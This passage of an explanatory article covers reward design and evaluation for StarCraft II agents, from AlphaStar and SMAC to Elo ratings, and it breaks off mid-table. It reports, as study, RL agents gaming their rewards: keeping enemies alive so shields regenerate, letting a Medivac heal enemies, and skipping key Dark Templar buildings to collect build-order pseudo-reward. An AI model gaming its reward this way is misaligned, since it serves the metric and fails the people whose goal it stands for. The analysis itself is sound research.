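The 2017 agents received the change in the Blizzard score as their reward instead of the game's result. This reward looks like potential-based shaping, with the score as the potential, but the theorem on such shaping covers only rewards added to the original one. If an agent received only correctly designed shaping rewards, all policies would earn the same return, so it would have no basis for choosing between them.

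The score favoured some policies over others because it didn't drop to zero at the end of the game. Without discounting, an agent's return was its final score minus its starting score, regardless of who won.

Discounting causes a further mismatch. The theorem requires γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the change in score is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The difference is (1 − γ)·Φ(s′), so the agent gets a small extra reward at every step for having a high score.

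The next table compares two invented games that both start with a score of 1,000, with γ = 1. The repaired reward in the last row is the result plus potential-based shaping. The potential is the score divided by 10,000 and drops to zero when the game ends.

| | Early attack that wins | Long game that ends in a draw |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 1,500 | 20,000 |
| Return from the change in score | 500 | 19,000 |
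| Return from the result | 1 | 0 |
| Return from the repaired reward | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The Blizzard score strongly favours the draw. The repaired reward favours the win by exactly 1, just as the result alone does.

Vinyals and colleagues did not test a reward like this, and it might not have been enough to make their agents win. The score is a crude potential because it leaves out the opponent, so a player's score can rise throughout a game even if the opponent is growing twice as fast.

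### Shaping or more training?

Experiments with Generals.io, a simpler online strategy game, show what a better potential can do. Players spread across a grid under a fog of war and try to capture the opponent's base. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, built a potential from three comparisons between the players, covering land, army size and castles, which produce soldiers. Each has the form

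φ(s) = log(own amount / enemy amount) / log(maximum ratio)

The measure used to shape the reward is zero when the players are level, and it gives a lead and an equal deficit opposite values of the same size. Without shaping, the agent soon spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. With shaping, it built up an advantage and took fewer risks, and it won 71.9% of its games against the agent trained without it.

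A year later, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) described an agent that reached superhuman play with a reward based only on wins and losses. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during its two months on the public ladder and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games.

They also compared the two rewards, with four training runs for each. After 24 hours the shaped agents led by 150 Elo points on average, which corresponds to winning about 70% of games. After 48 hours the lead had shrunk to 90 points, or about 63%, and the best unshaped agent was rated higher than two of the four shaped ones. Straka and colleagues hypothesize that the gap would keep shrinking with more training. The superhuman agent trained on roughly ten times as much play as the agents in this comparison.

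These results fit the theorem well. Shaping mostly made learning faster, although learning speed can determine how an agent plays if the computing budget runs out early.

Random play almost never captures a distant base, so an agent learning from wins and losses would rarely win at first. Straka and colleagues therefore began training with the two bases only 2 to 6 cells apart, then increased the distance in stages to 17 to 28 cells without changing the reward.

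Relying on extra training would be harder in StarCraft II. An average StarCraft II game has about 20 times as many steps as a Generals.io training game, which lasts about 730 turns. The new Generals.io simulator can also run more than 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor by playing many games at once, while a single copy of StarCraft II runs a few hundred steps per second.

*Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses human expertise to give each unit its own extra reward, and tests the method in SMAC's small StarCraft II battles with both frequent and sparse rewards.

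### How AlphaStar used human strategies

AlphaStar's main reward was the result of the game, without a discount. This gave it the right goal, but it still had to discover good strategies. In the AlphaStar paper, Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training will push it back to ground units. It is very unlikely to discover by chance the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well.

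DeepMind used human games to get around this. AlphaStar started from a policy that imitated people. During reinforcement learning, its main agents often received a description, called the statistic z, of a strategy from a human replay. It contains the player's 20-item build order and a record of the units, buildings, upgrades and effects that appeared during the game.

An agent with a z could earn a pseudo-reward, an extra reward for following the human strategy. For the build order, the pseudo-reward depended on the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the agent's build order into the human's. If the human built a gateway, a gas refinery, a stargate and an aircraft, and the agent built the same things in the same order but left out the stargate, the edit distance would be 1. For the other record, the pseudo-reward depended on the number of entries that differed.

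Each type of pseudo-reward was active only 25% of the time, and AlphaStar predicted it separately from the game's result. In some training games, and on the human ladder, the agents received no z and could choose their own strategy.

DeepMind also penalized AlphaStar for straying from human play. The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the agent's policy was from the one that imitated people. The divergence is zero if both policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities differ more. The penalty covers everything the agent does, while z describes what to build.

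DeepMind tested each use of human data in the same simplified setting as the speed limits.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and z | 1,540 |

The built-in Very Easy AI scored 418 on this scale, so an agent with the right reward but no human data was weaker than the easiest scripted opponent. Reinforcement learning raised the score from imitation by only 84 points without the penalty, but by 464 with it. A plausible explanation is that agents trained without the penalty soon abandon most of the strategies they learned from people.

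These additions can change which policy is best because they don't have the form that the theorem requires. An agent can earn the pseudo-reward in a game it loses, and the penalty discourages good moves that people rarely make. In this experiment, the benefits of the additions clearly outweighed any such harm.

### Skipping the units that matter

The pseudo-reward for build orders was easy to hack. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues built on AlphaStar's method to train a later agent, ROA-Star. They found that when a human strategy was unfamiliar, agents tended to build its common military units and skip the critical ones.

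One of the tested build orders leads to Dark Templar, soldiers that most enemy units can't see. The player must first build a Twilight Council and a Dark Shrine. An agent that skips both buildings and the two Dark Templar can still match the other 16 of the 20 items in order, so it would earn much of the pseudo-reward without carrying out the strategy.

Huang and colleagues changed the reward for some of their exploiters, the agents whose task is to find weaknesses in others. These agents received credit for each correct item only until their first mistake. In the Dark Templar example, skipping the Twilight Council would end the credit after five items. Training also directly increased the probability of building the item that the agent had missed. (ROA-Star's agents received a reward for scouting as well.)

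Huang and colleagues then trained agents on six build orders that the main agent had followed poorly. They measured how often an agent built the last item after getting everything before it right. This rate was 0 for all six build orders with AlphaStar's pseudo-reward, and between 0.50 and 0.80 with the new method.

The test favours the new method somewhat, because it uses difficult build orders and requires the exact sequence that the new method rewards. An agent that swapped two early items would fail even if it carried out the rest of the plan. The comparison also used Huang and colleagues' own version of AlphaStar's training, so we can't tell how often DeepMind's agents behaved this way. Still, leaving out a Dark Shrine is a significant deviation, since the strategy can't work without it.

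### A wrong goal or an unvisited situation?

An agent can play badly because its reward encourages the wrong behavior, or because the reward is right but the agent never reaches the situations it needs to learn from. One way to tell which is to work out what the best possible policy for that reward would do. The best policy for SMAC's original reward would keep enemies alive so that their shields regenerate and can be damaged again. Better training would only make the agents better at this, so the designers have to change the reward.

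The hovering Terran buildings are a different case, because the best policy for that reward does win the game. The agents never learned that policy because they never won. They needed human examples, easier starting positions or far more training.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, had a similar problem when they reproduced AlphaStar's method with far less computing power. They used almost the same rewards, yet in several attempts their main agent settled within days on one of two early Zerg attacks. They suspected that the agents had not explored enough. They kept the reward for winning and, among other changes, added more varied training opponents and handwritten guidance, such as which units counter which. The resulting agent beat two Grandmaster players 7–0 and 4–1.

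A wrong goal can also keep training from reaching some situations. If an agent earns its pseudo-reward without building Dark Templar, its training opponents get no practice against them.

Even a perfect reward reflects only the games an agent plays. If none of its training opponents use aircraft, an agent that can't shoot at aircraft will win as often as one that can, and both will receive the same +1 for each win.

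## Which smaller StarCraft II tasks are used, and what do they test?

When an agent loses a full game of StarCraft II, it is hard to tell whether its economy, scouting or fighting caused the loss. Researchers have therefore built smaller tasks from the game, most of which test only one or two skills. These tasks take less computing power, and rewards arrive sooner. But many of them always begin from the same position, against an enemy that follows the same orders, so an agent can learn to win that one battle without learning much about fighting in general.

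### The seven mini-games

The 2017 tools came with seven mini-games, each on a small map with a time limit.

| Mini-game | Task | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| MoveToBeacon | Walk one Marine (a basic Terran soldier) to a beacon, again and again | +1 per beacon reached |
| CollectMineralShards | Pick up scattered minerals with two Marines | Points for minerals collected |
| FindAndDefeatZerglings | Explore the map with three Marines and kill single Zerglings | Points for Zerglings killed |
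| DefeatRoaches | Fight waves of four Roaches, starting with nine Marines | +10 per Roach killed, −1 per Marine lost |
| DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings | The same, against Zerglings and exploding Banelings | +5 per enemy killed, −1 per Marine lost |
| CollectMineralsAndGas | Run a small base | Total resources collected |
| BuildMarines | Run a small base and train soldiers | Points for Marines built |

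Vinyals and colleagues trained agents on each mini-game for 600 million steps. They compared them with a DeepMind game tester, whom they describe as a novice, and with a StarCraft grandmaster. They also tried a method that involved no training: they generated many networks with random settings, tested each for 20 games and kept the best one. These are the average scores on three of the mini-games:

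| Player | MoveToBeacon | DefeatRoaches | BuildMarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands | 1 | 1 | Below 1 |
| Best untrained network | 25 | 51 | 8 |
| Best trained agent | 26 | 101 | 6 |
| Novice | 26 | 41 | 138 |
| Grandmaster | 28 | 215 | 133 |

MoveToBeacon needs almost no learning, since an untrained network scored within a point of the novice. In DefeatRoaches, the best trained agent got more than twice the novice's score and a little under half the grandmaster's.

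BuildMarines is the closest of the seven tasks to a full game. The agent has to build workers, collect minerals, and build supply depots and barracks before it can train Marines. The map removes every action not needed for this, but the trained agents still did slightly worse than the best untrained network. In CollectMineralsAndGas, only one of the three kinds of network learned to raise its income by building more workers. Other agents left their first workers mining, as most agents trained on the Blizzard score did in the full game.

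These scores are old. Panda and colleagues wrote in 2026 that simple agents saturate the mini-games, scoring too close to the maximum for the tasks to separate good methods from better ones. They don't list scores for each mini-game, so it is unclear how far this applies to BuildMarines.

### SMAC

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) removed the economy and kept only battles. SMAC's main list has 14 battles, and several older ones are still available. Most of their names abbreviate the armies. In 3s5z, each side has three Stalkers, which shoot, and five Zealots, which fight at close range. In 5m_vs_6m, five Marines face six.

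Each unit's agent sees other units only within a distance of 9 and can attack only within a distance of 6. The agents can't send each other messages. An agent can't tell whether a teammate that disappears from view has died or walked away. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy. Healing units can heal a teammate instead of attacking.

During training, the learning algorithm also receives the position and health of every unit on the map. Researchers call this centralized training with decentralized execution, because after training each agent acts only on its own observations. It suits problems such as teams of robots, which can share all their information in a simulator but not in the field.

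Two algorithms appear in most SMAC experiments. In QMIX, each agent scores its own actions, and a second network combines these scores into a Q-value, an estimate of the whole team's expected return. The second network is built so that the team's value never falls when one agent's score rises, so each agent can pick the action it scores highest. MAPPO trains the agents' policies directly, with help from a network that sees the whole battle and estimates how well it is going.

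SMAC rewards the team mainly for damage. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, give the values, which amount to the following total for a battle:

20 × (damage + 10 × kills + 200 for a win) / (total enemy health and shields + 10 × number of enemies + 200)

If five enemies have 100 health each, a team that wins earns 20. A team that kills four before losing earns 20 × 440 / 750, or about 11.7, so agents get useful feedback long before their first win. SMAC also offers a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, but Samvelyan and colleagues encourage using the damage reward to keep results comparable.

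SMAClite is a free imitation of SMAC that runs without StarCraft II, and its agents found a variant of the trick with regenerating shields. In the MMM2 battle, the enemy has a Medivac, an aircraft that heals other units. Michalski and colleagues report that SMAC's code deducts reward when enemies heal. They thought this was a mistake and left it out. Their agents then killed the Medivac last, and even stopped shooting at damaged enemies so that it could heal them. They averaged 24.63 on a scale that was supposed to end at 20. The deduction they left out works like the potential-based repair for shields. (SMAC's own handling of healing may not be watertight either, since Michalski and colleagues also note that regeneration can push its returns above 20.)

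### An enemy with a single order

According to Samvelyan and colleagues, the game's built-in AI controls the enemy army. Michalski and colleagues doubted this because the enemy behaved so simply. They ran randomly acting agents on three SMAC maps, varying the built-in AI's difficulty but keeping the random seed the same. The rewards matched to at least ten decimal places across difficulty levels. They then removed the computer player from the game, and the enemy units behaved exactly as before.

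At the start, a script in the map file gives SMAC's enemy its only order, which is to move towards the agents' starting point and attack anything on the way. The game's ordinary targeting rules determine which units it attacks. So when a paper reports beating SMAC's enemy at "level 7", the level doesn't indicate how strong that enemy was.

Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SMAC-Hard*, found the same order in the map files and described how agents exploit it. Enemy units that meet nobody on the way to the agents' starting point get stuck there, so a team can hide at first and then attack them one at a time. Deng and colleagues say that many algorithms win 3s5z_vs_3s6z this way, although SMAC's designers made it hard by giving the enemy an extra Zealot.

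SMAC looked difficult at first. In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), only QMIX made meaningful progress on any of the five "super hard" maps, and only on two of them. In *SMACv2* (2022), Ellis, Cook and colleagues cited near-perfect win rates on most SMAC maps, and in 2026 Panda and colleagues described SMAC as near saturation. Researchers still use its maps to test other kinds of agent, such as the controller with language-model planning in *JEV-Star* (2026).

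### Fighting without looking

Ellis and colleagues asked how much SMAC agents need to observe. They trained agents that received only the current time step and their own identity. Such an agent can't see where the enemy is or whether its teammates are alive. It can only learn a plan like "walk east for ten steps, then attack enemy 3". Researchers call this an open-loop policy, as opposed to a closed-loop policy, which reacts to observations.

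With MAPPO, the open-loop agents did as well as normal ones on four maps: bane_vs_bane, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and 2s3z. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m they were clearly worse but still won often. MAPPO's open-loop agents learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, where two large walkers face 64 Zerglings, but QMIX's did well there. Open-loop agents failed with both methods on only four SMAC maps: 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m. Ellis and colleagues plot the win rates as curves without giving exact percentages.

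In a second test, they trained a new network to predict the Q-values of trained QMIX teams from elapsed time alone, with every feature of the battle hidden. Its typical error was 5–10% of the average Q-value for most of a battle and peaked at about 15%. The battles evidently unfold in nearly the same way each time, so elapsed time is enough to estimate roughly how a battle stands.

The open-loop agents still got a little help from the current state of the game. Like the normal agents, they used SMAC's mask of available actions, which permits an attack on an enemy only when that enemy is in range. An agent can therefore put most of its probability on attacking, and the mask blocks the attack until an enemy is in range. This helps explain how agents that couldn't see the battle could fight at all, but the fixed starting positions still seem to matter more, because similar agents failed once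 Ellis and colleagues varied the battles.

SMACv2, their new version, makes three changes:

- It picks each team's units at random before every battle, from three types per race.
- It also randomizes where they start. In some battles, the enemy's positions mirror the agents' own, and in others the enemy surrounds them.
- Each type of unit gets its real sight and attack range from the game, with a minimum attack range of 2, instead of the same range for all.

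An open-loop policy could not learn to play well on any SMACv2 map. Hiding the battle's features increased the error in Q-value predictions by at least 12 percentage points on every SMACv2 map tested, compared with at most 7 on any SMAC map.

After 10 million training steps, ordinary agents won roughly half their battles when the armies were equal, and very few when their 20 units faced 23. SMACv2 tests agents on new battles drawn from the same distribution as the training battles, so it doesn't test how they handle kinds of battle they haven't seen before.

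Ellis and colleagues also built a harder variant in which agents need each other's information. Only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to keep seeing it, and in the recommended setting no other agent can ever see it. They removed the action mask because it would have revealed to the other agents which enemies were in range. QMIX and MAPPO nearly solved some of these battles when every agent could see normally, but struggled to reach even modest win rates under the restriction.

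### Changing the enemy's orders

SMACv2 varies the armies but keeps the enemy's simple script. Deng and colleagues' benchmark, SMAC-HARD, varies the script.

The first test on 10m_vs_11m used two simple enemies, one that always attacked the nearest agent and one that always attacked the weakest. QMIX and MAPPO learned to beat either enemy almost every time within 2 million steps. When the enemy chose between the two strategies at random before each battle, QMIX won only 36.88% of the time and MAPPO 39.38%.

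The two enemies require opposite responses. If the enemy shoots at the nearest unit, a badly hurt Marine should step back. If it shoots at the weakest, the same Marine should step forward and draw its fire while the others attack. Against a mixture, the agents have to work out which enemy they are facing during the battle.

For the full benchmark, Deng and colleagues had language models write and refine a set of enemy scripts. They then compared agents trained against a random mixture of these scripts with agents trained for 10 million steps against SMAC's default enemy, which nearly all the algorithms learned to beat close to 100% of the time. The table gives both groups' win rates against the new scripts.

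| Map | QMIX, trained on the new scripts | QMIX, trained on the default enemy | MAPPO, trained on the new scripts | MAPPO, trained on the default enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 96% | 4% | 64% | 5% |
| 1c3s5z | 96% | 7% | 54% | 10% |
| MMM | 99% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 79% | 62% | 97% | 34% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 34% | 53% | 94% | 54% |

Deng and colleagues tested four algorithms this way on 23 maps, which gives 92 win rates for agents trained against the default enemy. Sixty of those win rates were exactly zero, and on 12 maps no algorithm won any games.

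Agents may also lose to an unfamiliar enemy because it is stronger, so agents trained against the new scripts are needed as a comparison. On 8m and MMM, QMIX beat the new scripts nearly every time when trained against them, so the collapse there comes from training on a single enemy. On 2m_vs_1z, agents never beat the new script, whether or not they had trained against it. The new script makes this battle harder. Two Marines can beat the default Zealot by taking turns to shoot, because it keeps turning towards whichever Marine shot last. The new Zealot sticks to one Marine, which has to keep running very precisely while the other shoots.

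The agents' performance dropped less in 3s_vs_5z, where three Stalkers face five Zealots. Stalkers are faster, and the standard way to win is to shoot, retreat and shoot again, which players call kiting. Deng and colleagues suggest that three Stalkers can beat three Zealots by just attacking but need to kite against four or five, and that kiting also works against other scripts. As evidence, they cite win rates against the new scripts that rise with the number of Zealots, but only two of the four algorithms show this pattern. QPLEX, a relative of QMIX, won 36% of battles against three Zealots, 51% against four and 86% against five, while MAPPO rose less, from 41% to 54%. QMIX peaked at four Zealots, and HAPPO fell from 37% to zero. The explanation is plausible, but harder battles clearly don't guarantee that agents learn skills that transfer.

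Later papers also vary the enemy. *MARPO* (2025) reports results on both SMAC and SMAC-HARD, because SMAC's lack of different opponents often leads to overfitting. *SLICR* (2026) replaces the scripts with frozen copies of trained enemy teams. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the battle the same and adjusts several parts of the enemy's behavior separately. *HLSMAC* (2025) focuses instead on decisions about strategy.

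### Two-Bridge

In SMAC, the two armies start close together and the only way to win is to fight. Panda and colleagues released Two-Bridge in March 2026 to fill part of the gap between such battles and the full game. Its agents must cross a larger map and choose between two goals.

A cliff divides the map into left and right halves, and units can cross it only by two bridges. Each half has three regions where units may start. The agents control five Marines and fight enemy Marines, with no economy and no fog of war. They win by killing all the enemies or by bringing a Marine to an unguarded beacon, and the game ends as soon as they do either. They lose if all their Marines die or if five minutes pass.

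Two-Bridge has nine variants, which combine three enemy army sizes (three, five or eight Marines) with three layouts. In the base layout, the enemy and the beacon are both on the far side of the cliff. In the other two, either the enemy or the beacon is on the agents' side. The exact starting regions change from game to game, so the agents can't memorize a single route. The enemy stands still until provoked.

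The agents see a map of 32 by 32 cells that shows where units can walk and where each side's units are. They also receive the health of every unit, the elapsed time and the number of enemies left, but no exact coordinates. Each Marine can do nothing, move in one of eight directions, or attack one enemy, so it has 12, 14 or 17 possible actions depending on the size of the enemy army.

| Event | Reward |
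|---|---|
| Moving closer to the beacon | The average distance gained (negative for moving away) |
| Moving closer to the center of the enemy group | The average distance gained (negative for moving away) |
| Damage to enemies | +0.05 per point of health |
| Damage to own Marines | −0.05 per point of health |
| Killing an enemy | +1 |
| Reaching the beacon | +25 |
| Killing all enemies | +10 |
| Losing all Marines | −10 |
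| Running out of time | −15 |

Panda and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO and MaskPPO. MaskPPO uses a single network to command all five Marines, and it also lost 1 point for each of its Marines that died. Each algorithm had 10 million steps per variant and three runs with different random seeds.

None of the algorithms improved steadily when the enemy was on the agents' side or when both goals were across the cliff, and win rates in those variants generally stayed below 60%. The algorithms, especially MAPPO and MaskPPO, made clearer progress when the beacon was nearby. Most failures were timeouts. Combat wins were rare in every variant, even with five Marines against three.

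Panda and colleagues conclude that the agents don't commit to either goal. The reward may be partly responsible, although they didn't test this. When the Marines are on a straight line between the beacon and the enemy, the reward for stepping towards one exactly cancels the penalty for moving away from the other. The two distance rewards therefore bring the Marines to a place between the goals, where moving towards either one earns no net reward.

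Discounting also weakens the penalty for running out of time. All three algorithms used a discount factor of 0.99, and a game lasts up to 600 steps. At the start of a game, the −15 timeout penalty is worth only −15 × 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about −0.04, while losing all the Marines after 100 steps is worth −10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about −3.7. An agent that expects to lose a fight therefore does better to wait, much like the agent that kept its Terran buildings in the air.

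In one earlier pilot run, the agent sent a single Marine towards the upper right every time, wherever the beacon was, and won when the beacon happened to be in its path. In other pilots, the list of available attacks leaked the enemies' positions. Agents in one of these pilots often won fights when they outnumbered the enemy. The pilots also differed from the final version in other ways, but this result suggests that finding and reaching the enemy is a large part of what makes Two-Bridge hard.

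### Learning from replays, and a simpler game

AlphaStar Unplugged, the 2023 benchmark by Mathieu and colleagues, uses the full game, but agents learn from a fixed collection of human replays and play only when researchers test them. Training therefore doesn't require running the game, and every method gets the same data. The team's best agents won 90% of games against the imitation-only version of AlphaStar.

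An agent that learns only from replays can't try an action and see what happens. If it wrongly predicts that an attack no human ever made would work, the replays contain no example that shows the mistake. Thousands of people produced the replays, so they contain far more variety than games against one scripted enemy, but the agent still learns little about situations those people avoided.

Researchers can also use a simpler game such as microRTS, which Vinyals and colleagues called the most notable of the simplified strategy games built for research. Players still gather resources, build and fight, but on a small grid, so the game needs far less computing power than StarCraft II. It lacks StarCraft II's many units and its large population of human players and replays.

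### What are small tasks good for?

If the map, the starting position or the opponent never changes, an agent can memorize what the benchmark was meant to test. SMACv2 shows this for starting positions and SMAC-HARD for opponents. The game's physics can matter too. When Michalski and colleagues moved agents from SMAClite to the real SMAC without further training, one team's score fell from a perfect 20 to 8.96 on 3s5z, and another's fell from 20.25 to 4.48 on corridor. They stress that both teams still did better in SMAC than they had at the very start of their training (3.09 and 3.35), so some of what they learned transferred.

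Small tasks are useful because they isolate particular skills and can run on hardware most researchers have. Panda and colleagues cite an estimate that training at AlphaStar's scale takes more than a trillion steps, while they trained all their agents on one workstation with a single graphics card. In SMAC, a step of the 3s5z scenario takes about 0.013 seconds on a desktop processor, so simulating 10 million steps takes about 36 hours. SMAClite's faster version roughly halves that time and needs about 100 MB of memory instead of 600 MB.

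The smaller tasks need little computing power, which also makes controlled experiments possible. Ellis and colleagues could blind their agents, and Deng and colleagues could retrain four algorithms against new enemies on 23 maps. Either experiment would need far more computing power with full games. Most of the trouble came from treating a high win rate in one fixed battle as evidence of a general skill. Researchers can test for that skill with little extra computation by changing the battle after training. Ellis and colleagues also recommend testing on several benchmarks, since a field can overfit to one.

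## Why can a highly rated agent lose to a weak opponent?

A rating ranks players from weakest to strongest, but StarCraft II strategies don't always fit such a ranking. For example, a player might choose an early rush, an economy plan that puts everything into workers, or a defence plan that builds enough soldiers and fortifications to stop an early attack. The rush beats the economy plan, which has no army, and loses to the defence. But the economy plan beats the defence, which has spent resources guarding against an attack that never comes.

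If each of these wins were certain, the payoffs to the player in the left-hand column would be:

| | Against rush | Against economy | Against defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Economy | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Defence | +1 | −1 | 0 |

In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This game is non-transitive because its three plans form a cycle. Real players can scout and change plans during the game, but whole policies can form cycles too. DeepMind counted about 3 million such cycles among the agents from AlphaStar's training.

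Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that a ten-minute game of StarCraft contains cycles of at least 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Most of these strategies are silly, since the proof lets players signal to each other through their moves and then win or lose on purpose. In data from nine games, they also find the most cycling at middling skill and much less at the highest skill, a pattern shaped like a spinning top. Very strong players should therefore have fewer such weaknesses, but an agent can outrank nearly everyone it meets and still be far from the best possible play.

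### Self-play in circles

Suppose an agent starts with the economy plan and repeatedly trains until it beats its latest version. It learns to rush, then to defend, and then to play for the economy again. Each version beats the one before, which looks like steady progress, but after three rounds the agent is back where it started. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that self-play assumes transitivity, meaning that an agent that beats its latest version should also beat all the earlier ones.

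Fictitious self-play trains each new version against all the past ones, in equal proportions. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, write the update as

πₖ₊₁ = k/(k+1) · πₖ + 1/(k+1) · BR(πₖ)

where πₖ is the average of the first k versions and BR(πₖ) is the best response to it, meaning the policy that does best against that average. (They write it for two players with separate averages, which are the same here.)

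In the example, the second version rushes, and so does the third, because rushing beats the economy plan and ties with itself. If the agent switches whenever two plans are equally good, its first 15 versions consist of 4 economy plans, 5 rushes and 6 defences. Each plan's share approaches a third as more versions are added.

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this average over versions converges to a Nash equilibrium. The guarantee applies only to a player who picks among the versions at random, because the latest version on its own may still be a pure rush. It also assumes that each best response is well trained. Karthikeyan and Pant note that researchers with limited computing budgets have to stop training each response early, and that standard policies tend to overfit to recent opponents.

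### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In the three-plan game, both players therefore choose each plan a third of the time. The average payoff in equilibrium is the value of the game, v, which is zero here because both players have the same options. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least v on average, whatever the opponent does.

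Exploitability measures how far a policy π falls short of this guarantee:

exploitability(π) = max u(π′, π) − v

Here u(π′, π) is the opponent's average payoff when it plays π′ against π, and the maximum is over all possible π′. The π′ that reaches the maximum is the best response to π. The next table applies this to four policies.

| Policy | Rush earns | Economy earns | Defence earns | Exploitability |
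|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rush | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| 50% rush, 25% economy, 25% defence | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of the 15 versions above | −0.13 | +0.07 | +0.07 | 0.07 |
| A third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the second policy, an opponent who always defends gains 0.5 from the rushes and loses 0.25 to the economy plans, which leaves 0.25.

An unexploitable policy doesn't necessarily beat weak players by much. The equilibrium policy only breaks even against someone who always rushes. In *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), a near-equilibrium agent won only 30% of what a best response could have won against a weak opponent at Leduc poker, a small card game.

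### What a rating leaves out

Now suppose an agent meets 100 types of opponent equally often. It wins 95% of its games against 99 of them and 10% against the last. Its average win rate is

(99 × 95% + 1 × 10%) / 100 = 94.15%

but its worst case is 10%. The Elo system predicts the result of a match from the difference between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If all the opponents have the same rating, the agent's average win rate puts it about 483 points above them. Without the weakness, it would be 512 points above them, so the weakness lowers its rating by only 29 points. A second agent that won 90% of its games against every type of opponent would have no such weakness, but it would be rated about 100 points lower than the first.

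The first agent's rating also depends on how often opponents exploit the weakness. If the dangerous type appeared in more than 53% of games, the agent would lose more than it won. A person who knows the trick can use it every time, but people rarely get this chance on the ladder, particularly if the agent plays anonymously, as AlphaStar did. In the AlphaStar paper, Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their ladder test did not directly measure how exploitable the agent was under repeated play. A short test may also miss the weakness. AlphaStar's final version played 30 games with each race, and if one opponent in 100 uses the trick, there is a 74% chance that none will in 30 games.

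Elo has trouble with cycles because it gives each player a single number. The three plans would all get the same rating, so Elo would predict an even match between any two of them, although one always beats the other.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that Elo ratings can put players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 in 55% of games, and player 2 beats player 3 in 95%. Player 1 is more likely to win against either opponent, but player 2 gets the higher rating because its average win rate is higher (70% against 55%).

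An agent's rating also depends on which opponents it is tested against. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes how near-copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings. Adding 100 copies of an opponent that an agent beats raises the agent's average without any improvement in the agent. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes Nash averaging, which weights opponents by their share in an equilibrium so that copies make no difference. The paper also proposes a version of Elo with several numbers per player, which can represent cycles. Neither method can account for opponents missing from the evaluation.

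### Where blind spots come from

One cause is that certain situations never arise in self-play, such as air attacks when no copy of the agent builds aircraft. Researchers can check this by searching the training games for the situation. If it is almost absent, and the agent learns to handle it after practice games that start from it, then lack of practice was the problem.

Some strategies also take too many steps to discover by chance, like the effective use of aircraft in AlphaStar's training. If a strategy requires 20 correct choices in a row and an exploring agent gets each one right a fifth of the time, it would complete the sequence about once in 95 trillion attempts. To test this explanation, researchers can show some agents a human example of the strategy and give others the same amount of training without it. If the first group masters the strategy and beats the original agent, while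 the second group never finds it, then the difficulty was in discovering the strategy.

A third cause is hidden information. An agent may know how to counter a strategy but fail to scout for it. The agent in *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained by self-play without fog of war, so it had no reason to learn scouting. For games with fog, its designers added a separate module that sends Overlords, flying Zerg units, to fixed places on the map and estimates the enemy's army from what they see. *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft* (Gehring, Ju and colleagues, 2018) addressed the problem during training. Its agent for the original StarCraft had to choose a strategy from partial observations, and its training included an additional prediction task that used the full game state.

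If an agent starts winning the same matchups once it receives the missing information, it had already learned the counter. This test works best for an agent that has trained with such information, since the extra input may disrupt the play of others. Han and colleagues report that their TStarBot-X agent successfully countered its opponents' units. It built many Hydralisks, which can shoot upwards, against flying Mutalisks, and more Overseers, which can detect hidden units, against burrowing Lurkers.

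Finally, the network may misjudge an unfamiliar pattern even when it can see everything relevant, although neural networks often cope well with new situations. Timbers and colleagues found a Go agent that predicted certain victory in positions it was about to lose, at least under the scoring rules that computers use. They guessed that it had seen such boards only at the start of its training and had since forgotten them. Researchers can look for such misjudgments by comparing the network's predicted chance of winning with the actual results. If the prediction stays high until the game is nearly lost, the network has misjudged the position. If the agent correctly predicts a loss but can't find a good reply, the loss has another cause.

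These causes can occur together. An agent that never faces aircraft in training has no reason to scout for them, and its network may misjudge them when they arrive.

### Measuring robustness

Researchers use several measures to look for weaknesses, each of which misses something.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against fixed opponents | Whether the agent beats a known standard | Strategies those opponents don't use |
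| Minimum win rate against past versions | Whether the agent has forgotten how to beat an earlier version | Strategies that no version has used |
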